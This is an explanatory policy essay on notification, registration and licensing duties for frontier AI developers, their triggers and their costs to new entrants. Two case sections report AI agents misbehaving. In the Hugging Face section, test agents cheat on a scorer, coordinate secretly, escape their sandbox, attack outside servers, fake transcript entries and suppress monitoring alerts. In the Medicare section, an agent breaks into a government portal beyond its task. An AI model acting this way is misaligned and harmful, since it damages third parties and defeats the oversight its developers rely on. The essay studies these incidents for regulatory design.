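# Notification, Registration and Licensing of Frontier AI Developers: How Strict to Be, and What It Costs New Entrants

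## Notification, registration and licensing defined

Governments that want some control over the most capable AI models have a few legal tools, but people use the names of those tools loosely. Frontier developers are the companies that train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. A government can ask such a company to report what it is doing, to put itself on an official list, to give notice and then wait, or to get permission first. Complying with any of these takes money and time. The burden tends to be heaviest for challengers, meaning developers trying to enter or catch up, which usually have less cash and revenue than the incumbents already selling frontier models at scale. Anyone designing such a regime has to judge how much safety a stricter tool adds and how many challengers it keeps out.

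In 2023 OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models, and several US senators made licensing proposals. Legislatures then passed much milder measures. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a demanding bill, S.B. 1047, in September 2024 and signed a lighter transparency law, S.B. 53, a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and by June 2026 Illinois had approved a similar bill. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine such frameworks. They share a core in which developers write and publish a safety framework, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House began to consider government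 review before release. The executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme, and according to Koonin, writing for the Hoover Institution, it expressly rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing.

### Training compute and the 10^26 line

A law of this kind needs a way to identify the models it covers, preferably before anyone knows what they can do. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" (quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025). Integer operations work on whole numbers, and floating-point operations work on numbers with a fractional part.

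The figure is a total number of operations, though people often confuse it with speed because chip makers rate their chips in operations per second. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second reaches 10^26 in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Engineers estimate the total for an ordinary language model by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens comes to 1.2 × 10^26, just over the threshold.

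The US executive order required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government, have people attack the model in search of dangerous behaviour, and secure its weights against theft, as Heim and Koessler explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). President Trump has since revoked the order, but most of the state bills still use its threshold, often alongside one for revenue or spending. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US figure. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counts three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so these are outside estimates and the true count is probably higher.

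Toner and Fist, reporting on workshops that two Washington research centres held in 2023, give the main reasons for using a measure as crude as compute. For a given type of model, compute correlates closely with capability, and it is fairly easy to define and check. A very high threshold also exempts small developers automatically, since only a few companies can afford to reach it. Toner and Fist also expected that once crossing the threshold brought a real burden, developers would change how they counted compute to stay below it, much as people split bank transactions to stay under the $10,000 at which American banks must report them.

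### Know, identify, delay, refuse

Suppose a challenger called Tern has trained the model just described. It finishes on 1 March and wants to sell access from 1 April.

Under a notification duty, a developer must give the authority information but does not have to wait for approval. Tern, for example, files its training compute, test results and safety measures, and depending on the law it may also have to report the start of training or any later incident. Tern can release its model on 1 April whether or not an official has read the file. If an official reads it on 10 April and is alarmed, the notification duty alone gives her no power to act. She would also need a suspension power, which is the authority to halt a model that did not need permission to be released.

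Registration lets the authority identify developers or their models. Tern, or its model, must be on an official list before sales begin. The authority must enter anyone who files the required information, so a clerk can send back an incomplete form but cannot turn down a complete one because the model looks dangerous. On 1 April this is more or less notification with a certificate, but differences appear later. Selling an unregistered model is an offence in itself, and when a hospital and a bank each report a strange failure in May, the entry lets officials see that both were using the same model. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a 2023 legal essay by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, counts this among the best arguments for a registry, because without one officials may struggle to work out which system an incident report is about.

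A waiting period lets the authority delay a launch. If the period is 30 days and Tern files on 1 March, it may release its model on 31 March. If it files on 20 March, it must wait until 19 April. If the authority does nothing in that time, Tern may go ahead. To delay the release further, officials must act before the period ends, using whatever power the statute gives them.

Under licensing, or prior approval, a developer may not release a model, or even train it, until the authority approves, and the authority can refuse. Tern applies on 1 March but has no fixed date on which it may launch. If the authority has four examiners and a long queue, Tern may still be waiting in September, even though nobody has found anything wrong with its model.

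A waiting period and a licence might take the same number of days when the authority works promptly, but they differ in what happens if it doesn't respond. If the authority is slow or short of staff, a developer can proceed once the waiting period ends, which exposes the public to the risk of a model that nobody examined, whereas a licence applicant must keep waiting for approval.

Statutes do not always use these words in these senses. American law speaks of pesticide "registration", but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before it approves a pesticide, so the scheme is in effect a licence. Guha and colleagues similarly point out that a registry that publishes its entries works as public disclosure, and that a compulsory government review of audits before release works as licensing. A reader can classify a new bill more reliably by checking whether a complete filing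 can still fail and what happens if no official replies than by relying on the bill's title.

### Friedman's ladder

An older version of this vocabulary comes from chapter 9 of *Capitalism and Freedom*, where the economist Milton Friedman (1962) distinguished three levels of control over occupations. Registration requires people who engage in an activity to list their names, and nobody willing to do so can be refused. Under certification, the state vouches for a person's skill but lets people without a certificate do the same work. In most American states at the time, for example, anyone could be an accountant, but only people who had passed an examination could call themselves certified public accountants. Licensing prohibits anyone without a licence from doing the work, on pain of a fine or jail.

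Friedman's registration matches the one above. His scheme has no waiting period, but it includes certification, which the AI tiers lack. Under certification, a government laboratory would test Tern's model and publish a verdict, and Tern could sell the model whatever the verdict was. Friedman preferred this to licensing almost everywhere. The usual argument for licences is that customers cannot judge quality for themselves, and he thought a certificate solved this by giving them the information. Certification also limits abuse, because customers can go to uncertified practitioners if the certified ones keep their numbers too low.

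Friedman took one argument for licensing more seriously, that incompetent work can harm third parties, as when a physician's mistake starts an epidemic. Frontier AI laws are largely about such harm. The current state bills define catastrophic risk by thresholds such as 50 or 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and most of the victims would be people who never bought the model. A certificate that buyers are free to ignore does little to protect those people, so Friedman's preference for certification does not easily apply to frontier AI.

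Friedman's warning about who ends up running such schemes applies better to AI. The people who care most about a trade's rules are those already in it, and he cites a survey which found that 75 per cent of American licensing boards consisted entirely of licence holders. He also thought that registration tends to lead to certification, and certification to licensing. AI has so far gone the other way, from calls for licences in 2023 to transparency laws in 2025, but that record is very short compared with his.

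### Licensing a firm and approving a product

Friedman's licences are held by individuals, and the closest equivalent for a company is a licence for the firm. The authority assesses the firm's staff, security and procedures, and the licence covers any models the firm later makes. Under product approval, the authority assesses each model separately, as with medicines. Some regimes combine the two. An American vaccine maker files its trial data and draft labels, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may also inspect the manufacturer. The AI proposals of 2023 differed on whether to license the firm or approve each model, and on whether the licence should come before training or before release.

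Firm licensing and product approval burden Tern quite differently. Under firm licensing, Tern needs a licence before it earns any revenue, while an incumbent that already holds one can launch its next model without a new application. Product approval applies to each release, so an incumbent with eight releases a year goes through it eight times. This spreads the burden more evenly but slows every developer.

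Product approval also needs a rule for when an update is large enough to require a new application, because developers change their models after release, sometimes to fix the faults that worry regulators. The FDA has begun to let medical device manufacturers describe certain future changes in their first application, so that the original approval covers those changes. Guha and colleagues doubted that the FDA's methods and timelines would suit frontier models, which have no single setting or patient group to base such a plan on.

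### How a rule raises the cost of entry

Entry cost is what a rule adds to the money, time and risk of becoming a competitor. The most familiar part is the fixed cost of compliance, which takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose a filing requires $2 million of legal, testing and security work. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $20 billion a year, and 10% for a company with $20 million. People who argue about licensing often compare it to drug approval, and Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $985 million to bring a new drug to market. That figure covers all research and development, much of which a careful company would have to pay for anyway, so it is a poor measure of the cost of the approval rule alone.

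Delay costs money even when the filing is cheap, because Tern pays for its staff and data centre while it waits and has no sales to cover those costs.

Licensing also burdens entrants with uncertainty. Friedman observed that an examination taken after medical training raises the cost of entry mainly because getting in may take longer and the candidate can never be sure of succeeding. But someone who has already paid for medical school will keep applying, so a late hurdle keeps out far fewer people than control over admission to medical school. This suggests that a licence to train an AI model would keep out more challengers than a licence to release one, because the firms it stopped would have no finished model to keep seeking approval for. A training licence would also cover dangers that a release licence misses, such as theft of the model before launch. Friedman thought the larger effect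 in medicine came from people who looked at the requirements and never applied. A regulator's refusal statistics would not include AI developers deterred in the same way.

Licensing can also treat newcomers unequally. A 1929 study of barbering rules covered eighteen states, none of which required an aspiring barber to graduate from a barber college. By the time Friedman wrote, states typically required such a diploma and at least a thousand hours of instruction. Established practitioners who help set the standard for entrants have a reason to set it high. In AI this could happen without bad faith if officials copied the largest laboratories' existing practices into the rule.

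### What Guha and colleagues concluded in 2023

Guha and colleagues wrote the fullest early study of whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing could work. They prepared it around a law-review symposium in 2023, and it appeared in print in December 2024. For each tool, they ask whether compliance is technically possible, whether the government has the people and powers to run it, and whether it would reduce the harm it targets without damaging other goals. They find problems with all four.

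They find disclosure the easiest to set up, since the developer does most of the work. But a law can require information that nobody has, such as a forecast of a model's effects on society or a reliable account of why it gave a particular answer.

Registration is, in their view, harder than it looks. The criteria for which models must be registered may miss the risky ones, partly because users can make a model more capable after release by training it further or connecting it to other software. Someone also has to check the entries. In a sample of American clinical trials, almost 55 per cent broke the federal rules on reporting results, despite possible fines of thousands of dollars a day, and officials were reluctant to punish anyone.

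Licensing has the same problems and also requires a pass mark. This is hard to set for a general-purpose model because there is no single use to test against, whereas engineers designing a crash test know what a crash looks like. The authority would need scarce experts (fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States went into public service in 2022), and developers abroad could escape its oversight. The authors also expected licences to strengthen incumbents. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short brief on the same work, adds that setting up the necessary agency and standards would take months, if not years.

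They saw no agency equipped to carry out audits and no mature profession of independent auditors. They thought auditing could still work if a public body oversaw the auditors, as in American accounting. That model has flaws too. The accounting overseer expected to find deficiencies in 40 per cent of the 2022 audits it inspected. Their recommendations were modest, chiefly incident reporting and supervised outside audits, and they did not propose a new super-regulator for AI.

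Some of these objections have held up better than others. They feared that paperwork would overwhelm registries, and pointed to the more than 120,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face. That is a fair objection to a broad registry, but it is weak against a 10^26 threshold, which on the estimates above catches only a handful. The government has also gained some experience. By mid-2026 the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements to evaluate models before release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, though these are voluntary, and testing for willing companies is less work than running a compulsory queue. There is still no pass mark. The frameworks that CSIS compares mostly leave developers to define their own risk thresholds, which would give an official very little basis for refusing a licence.

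## Choosing what triggers the duty

A law that imposes any of these duties must specify which event triggers it. The trigger could be becoming a frontier developer, starting a training run, beginning to use a model internally, releasing it, or substantially modifying it. An early trigger lets the authority prevent more, but little is known about the model at that point. Better evidence is available later, after the developer has already spent most of its money.

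*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Developers rarely publish how that cost divides between stages, so the figures for Tern here are invented. Suppose its model costs $500 million: $50 million for staff, data and small trial runs, $350 million for the main training run, and $100 million for further training, testing and preparing the launch.

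### Five possible triggers

The earliest trigger is based on the company rather than on a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The authority can then set rules for security, staff vetting and internal oversight before a dangerous model exists. The company can describe its budget and safeguards, but it may not have a model yet. If the authority refuses at this point, a company that is only planning to spend that much loses its setup costs, which for Tern are some part of the first $50 million. A company covered because of last year's spending has already spent more than $1 billion.

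At the start of a training run, the authority can still stop the model from being made, which also prevents its theft, a leak or an accident in testing. The developer knows how much compute it will use, how it will guard the weights, and what its smaller models could do. Smaller models are a weak guide to what the new one will do. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, note that overall performance improves smoothly with scale while particular skills sometimes appear abruptly, though researchers dispute how real the jumps are. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, nevertheless imagines that advance notice of large runs could grow into a required safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is acceptably safe) and eventually into prior approval, as with rocket launches. He thinks the extra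 burden would be small because companies already assess such runs internally. This is more plausible for an incumbent with a safety department than for Tern. A refusal costs Tern its $50 million, plus whatever it owes on data-centre contracts.

Once the model exists, someone can steal it, and a ban on internal use does not prevent that. The authority can still stop the company from using the model to write its software, run its systems or trade on financial markets. The developer can now learn much more about the model by testing it. But testing a model means running it, so the rule has to permit tests and set a standard for containing them. S.B. 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to assess a model's risks after training and before using or releasing it, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. By this stage Tern has spent at least $400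 million.

Just before release, the developer knows most about the model and the authority can still keep it from the public. If the developer plans to publish the weights, this is also the authority's last chance to intervene, because nobody can recall the copies. Even thorough testing is incomplete. Anderljung and colleagues point to users who considerably improved released models just by asking them to reason step by step. A refusal at this stage puts the whole $500 million at risk, but it need not be final. Belfield expects regulators to ask for more tests, more safeguards or further training, in which case Tern loses time but keeps its model.

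A refusal costs a developer least when it applies to a modification, because the developer loses only what it spent on the change and can usually keep selling the old version. There is also a record of how the original behaved in use. Deciding which changes count is difficult, and transitional rules for older models have the same problem. California's S.B. 53 requires a new public report for a "substantially modified version", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which means more than 10^25 operations for a model trained with 3 × 10^25.

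According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the EU test applies only to outside modifiers, so the original provider's further training never creates a new model, however extensive it is. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that an outside developer whose changes to a systemic-risk model cross the threshold takes on every systemic-risk duty, including notifying the Commission. The original provider already has those duties. But a challenger building on an incumbent's open model can trigger a new notification with a training run that would not have triggered one if the incumbent had done it.

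### The argument for a licence before training

Anderljung and colleagues wrote their white paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and other organisations. They first consider requiring developers to get a licence before deploying a model widely, but think this may be inadequate for models that could cause large-scale harm.

The first worry about a duty triggered by deployment is theft and leaks. Training a frontier model is very expensive but running one is far cheaper, so someone who steals the weights avoids most of the expense, and a thief will not apply for a deployment licence. It is also hard to say when deployment begins, because companies use their models internally and give paid testers access well before launch. In February 2023, for example, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted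 copies on several websites. Whether a licence for "wide" deployment would have applied to Meta's limited release depends on how the rule is drafted. Finally, a company may never intend to release a model. It might use the model to develop inventions and sell those instead, in which case a duty triggered by release would never apply.

They therefore suggest a development licence as a possible complement. It could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new run. They compare it with the special certificate that experimental aircraft need before flying in the United States, and with the American programme that requires laboratories holding certain dangerous pathogens to register and accept inspections.

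The risk of theft before release shows fairly convincingly that some duty has to apply by then, but it is a weaker argument for requiring permission to train. An authority could set a security standard and inspect for it without judging whether a particular training run should go ahead. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023, and they wanted subsidies to limit the cost to smaller organisations.

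### The argument for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan also want oversight to start before release, but they think it should not be tied to the model. They argue in part that training compute is becoming a worse proxy for danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models largely by spending more computation on each answer. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A legislature could instead make dangerous abilities the trigger, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

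The rest of their case is about risks that don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an algorithmic secret, or a saboteur might get a job at the lab. Two models might each be fairly harmless but become dangerous when the developer connects them. They compare frontier developers with banks, whose safe products can quickly become risky if the firm's internal processes fail. By contrast, what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory seldom makes that drug more dangerous.

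Under their approach, a covered company would report regularly on new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or deploying, and would report major decisions between those regular reports. Nobody would have to decide whether a modified model counts as a new one. Their proposal establishes who owes duties, but they take no position on how strict the regime should be or what an official may stop. The options they describe range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

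They consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the line. They reply that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that with so few frontier companies the trick would be obvious. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models made by companies below the line, and they admit they have no very good answer to it. Tern, for example, trains a model above 10^26 operations on half the spending that would bring it under their sample clause. This spares a challenger the cost of compliance but leaves a potentially dangerous model unsupervised. They also mention a hybrid, in which training one very large model brings the whole company under the rules. S.B. 53 is close to this. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it covers any developer that has "trained or initiated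 the training" of a model above 10^26 operations, and adds duties for those with revenue above $500 million.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. It ran the models as agents, which act on their own over many steps, inside isolated virtual computers, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

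On 8 July the agents started leaving one another messages in an internal store of software packages, and they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it with the breach the next day.

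A rule triggered by release would not have applied to what the agents did in the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI at first described the most capable model involved as "pre-release", which would have meant that a release authority would eventually review it. But OpenAI's technical report in August called the model that did most of the damage an internal research prototype that it never meant to release, so no such review would have taken place. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, but in a test configuration with reduced safeguards, so a reviewer of the commercial version would have examined a different set-up.

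This supports Anderljung and colleagues' conclusion, though mostly through their point about models that nobody plans to release, since no one stole the weights. It is less certain that their development licence would have prevented the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during a training run, and the first successful use of the package store to reach the internet to 26 May. An internal team saw some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package store. They repaired it, and cyber testing resumed on 7 July. None of this could have appeared in an application filed before training began. A licence would have helped if it had required stronger isolation from the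 start or let officials follow the run and halt it.

The May runs were also reinforcement learning, which developers usually apply to a model they have already trained. A rule triggered only by the start of a large initial training run might not have covered them. S.B. 53 avoids this gap by counting later fine-tuning toward the compute total.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach has better coverage, because the rules would have applied to OpenAI throughout, whichever model was running and whether or not it was for sale. But their reporting duty depends on the company understanding what it has seen, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the message board was. Periodic reports are also slow. S.B. 53 normally requires large developers to send the state a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, according to an analysis for the California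 Legislature, and the attack ended less than nine weeks after the first message.

The same law requires faster reports of critical safety incidents, but its definition of these fits this case badly. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and neither OpenAI nor METR describes any. Deceiving the developer's monitoring counts if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. METR found that agents had faked entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, so a lawyer could argue that this does or does not count.

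The evidence for the attack itself is good because METR saw more than a thousand transcripts, although OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report. The evidence for the warning signs in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI's own account, which METR did not check. According to that account, the company had several chances to stop, and no outsider had the information or the power to make it stop. A training licence or a company-wide trigger would provide that power only if the legislature wrote it into the law.

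### What the trigger means for a challenger

If the authority refuses Tern before training, Tern loses a plan and about $50 million. If it refuses before release and Tern cannot fix the problem, Tern loses the whole run and $500 million. For investors who put the chance of refusal at one in five, the expected loss is $10 million in the first case and $100 million in the second. An incumbent can cover such a loss from other sales. Under a rule that governs only release, it can also keep using the refused model internally, perhaps to help build the next one. Tern could do the same, but it needs revenue from customers to pay for its data centre.

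By this calculation, a challenger should prefer the early decision. But an official who decides early is judging a model that nobody has tested, and a cautious one may refuse more often, leaving the company with nothing to resubmit.

A legislature can reduce the problem by requiring each check as soon as it can be done. An inspector can check Tern's security, the isolation of its test environment and its ability to halt a run before Tern spends the $350 million, but can't check what the model is able to do until it exists. S.B. 1047 took roughly this approach. It would have required safety protocols and a means of shutdown before training, and an audited risk assessment before use or release. Tern would still face a decision with $500 million at stake, but it would be much less likely to lose it over a security fault that an inspector could have found before the run began.

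## Reporting and notification duties

The mildest duty these triggers can impose is to file a report. Its drafters must decide who files, what the report contains, when it is due, which office receives it, who else may read it, and what happens if a developer doesn't file. A short deadline achieves little if nobody monitors the inbox that receives the report, as the Australian government found in September 2026.

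### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Under section 4.2, a company developing, or showing an intention to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to keep the federal government informed about its current and planned training, who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

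Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. Officials could compare these reports with those on training runs, and question a company that owned such a cluster but had never reported a run.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that in late 2023 the order covered only systems more advanced than any that existed. The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The scheme left little public evidence about whether compulsory reports were useful.

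### Article 52 of the EU AI Act

In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the day its model reaches 10^25 operations or the day it knows the model will, so the notice can fall due before training starts. Suppose Tern plans to sell in Europe, and its board approves the compute budget on 1 October for a run that begins in November. Tern already knows from the plan that the model will use twelve times the threshold, so its notice is due by 15 October, four and a half months before training ends on 1 March.

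The notice puts the model in the systemic-risk class, whose providers must test their models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A provider that wants to avoid these duties can submit arguments with the notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the class. This route should matter most to a challenger that has used a great deal of compute to train a model well behind the leaders.

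The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, including, as CSIS notes, one below the threshold. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class, subject to commercial confidentiality. A provider does not have to wait for a reply after filing the notice, and any power to restrict a model comes from other articles of the Act.

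### California's S.B. 53

California requires two main kinds of document, one at release and one after an incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. For a developer of Tern's size, the report covers little more than contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Developers above the law's revenue threshold must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. Because developers may publish the report on the day of release, officials are not guaranteed time to read it first.

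A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. The incident report is short and covers the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, members of the public can file through the same portal, so a company attacked by an AI agent could report the attack without waiting for the developer. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

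The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, but the office may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary without names.

A large developer that fails to file risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller developers, so Tern must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't. This limits a challenger's legal risk, but it also leaves officials with little power over a small company that has built a dangerous model.

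Other regimes set different deadlines. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily to show compliance with the AI Act, sets deadlines by severity. They range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

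### Filings so far and what they cost

It is unclear how many notices the Commission has received, or whether it has pursued anyone for failing to send one. Its power to fine model providers began only in August 2026. The web page for California's portal gives no count either, so the first official figures may come in the 2027 summary.

Reliable figures for the burden in hours or dollars are hard to find. The Californian legislature stated in the bill that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, which suggests that the extra paperwork would add little to their workload. But legislators have an interest in understating the burden of their own bill, and the finding concerns incumbents, while a new entrant may be writing its first such documents. However, a developer can meet the Californian duty with a system card, the technical description that many companies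 already publish with a model, and a basic one looks like a few hours' work.

Finding incidents probably costs much more than filing reports about them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Tern would have fewer runs to search, but it would still need complete logs, software to search them and staff who could recognise an intrusion. A legislature that counts only the cost of filing will underestimate how much the duty adds to the cost of entry.

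### The Medicare portal

That review uncovered a good test case for reporting deadlines. Early on 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to the portal where another agency, Services Australia, publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

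Information Age used almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia until it emailed the agency on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the intrusion. OpenAI had apparently not identified the intrusion for the first 54 of those 83 days.

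A deadline would have had very different effects depending on when it started to run.

| Clock starts | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The intrusion, 19 June | 22 June | 4 July |
| OpenAI's internal record, 12 August | 15 August | 27 August |

OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. Counting from that date, a 72-hour reporting duty would have brought the news 26 days sooner, and a 15-day duty 14 days sooner. OpenAI may have recorded the incident before then, so both deadlines could have fallen earlier. Either duty would have reduced how long the portal's flaw stayed open to anyone else who found it, but the report would have come too late to warn of the Hugging Face attack, which had ended a month before.

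If counted from the intrusion, both deadlines fall before that attack began on 11 July. But a developer cannot report what it has not noticed, so a deadline counted this way mostly penalizes late detection. The California Assembly analysis of S.B. 53 describes the deadline as 15 days "of the incident", while the enacted text counts from discovery. In the Medicare case, counting from discovery would move the deadline 54 days later.

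A reporting clock that starts at discovery has the opposite fault, because a company that seldom checks its logs will seldom trigger it. One remedy is to start the clock when any employee has good reason to suspect an incident, and to require companies to search their logs at fixed intervals. If OpenAI had been required to review each run within 30 days and report within 72 hours of a finding, the Australians would have heard by about 22 July, provided the review caught the intrusion. That would still have been too late to help Hugging Face. For the agents' earlier misuse of OpenAI's package store, the suspicion rule might have started the clock sooner, since staff saw some of it in May and June.

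How quickly a government can respond also depends on where the developer sends its notice. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox meant for security tips from the public, and Services Australia staff first saw the message in a daily check almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported, but he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. A duty to call a national desk staffed around the clock would have saved some of those nine days without changing the developer's deadline.

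All of this assumes that the developer had a duty to report the incident, and under S.B. 53 it probably did not. No injuries were reported, and nothing suggests damage near a billion dollars. The law's deception provision covers a model that deceives its own developer, but this agent bypassed the defences of someone else's website. Even if the incident had qualified, the report would have gone to an emergency office in California. Foreign governments are not among the bodies with which that office may share reports, and the law does not require developers to tell the victim. A broader definition of an incident and a duty to warn the affected system's owner would have helped Australia more than cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to three.

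### Using a report without a veto

The Medicare email led to action even though the Australian government had no power over OpenAI's models. Services Australia was already strengthening its systems on 14 September, while it was still checking the flaw. The government later set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027. When the danger is a flaw in someone's defences, whoever can fix the flaw most needs the report. A report helps much less when the danger lies in the model itself, because the recipient can only ask the developer to stop.

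Reports can also let officials compare developers. If one company reports ten escapes from its test environments for every one that a rival reports, it might have worse containment or better monitoring. To tell which, officials would need to know how many runs each company had made and how thoroughly it had searched them. They get little help from S.B. 53 because, according to the Assembly analysis, it sets no particular standard for disclosures and leaves developers to describe their own methods. The public will see only totals that don't name developers. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting frontier regulation with broad principles and adding detail over time, though they accept that some requirements could be specific from the start. A common incident form, with the number of runs searched and the dates of the event and its discovery, seems an obvious candidate for a specific requirement.

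Reports can give authorities evidence for later action, and in one California case the authorities say they lacked such reports. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after an investigation and a subpoena. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, and quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". He alleges that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

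Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a fifth of the maximum penalty under S.B. 53 for each report a large developer fails to file. Bonta also wants the court to order secure test environments and better monitoring, and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he is challenging. Those orders could matter far more than the fines, but he filed the suit four months after the attack.

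Part of his case rests on what OpenAI chose to publish, including its finding that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less. Voluntary promises do little to prevent this, since companies can word them loosely. Google DeepMind's framework promised only that the company "aims to share information" with authorities if a model posed a serious risk it had not reduced, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules. Compulsory reporting makes candour less of a disadvantage, because competitors have to report too. S.B. 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless made reasonably and in good faith, and penalises large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. An attorney general can then compare what a company wrote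 before an incident with what its logs contain, which is easier than proving that its testing was a public nuisance.

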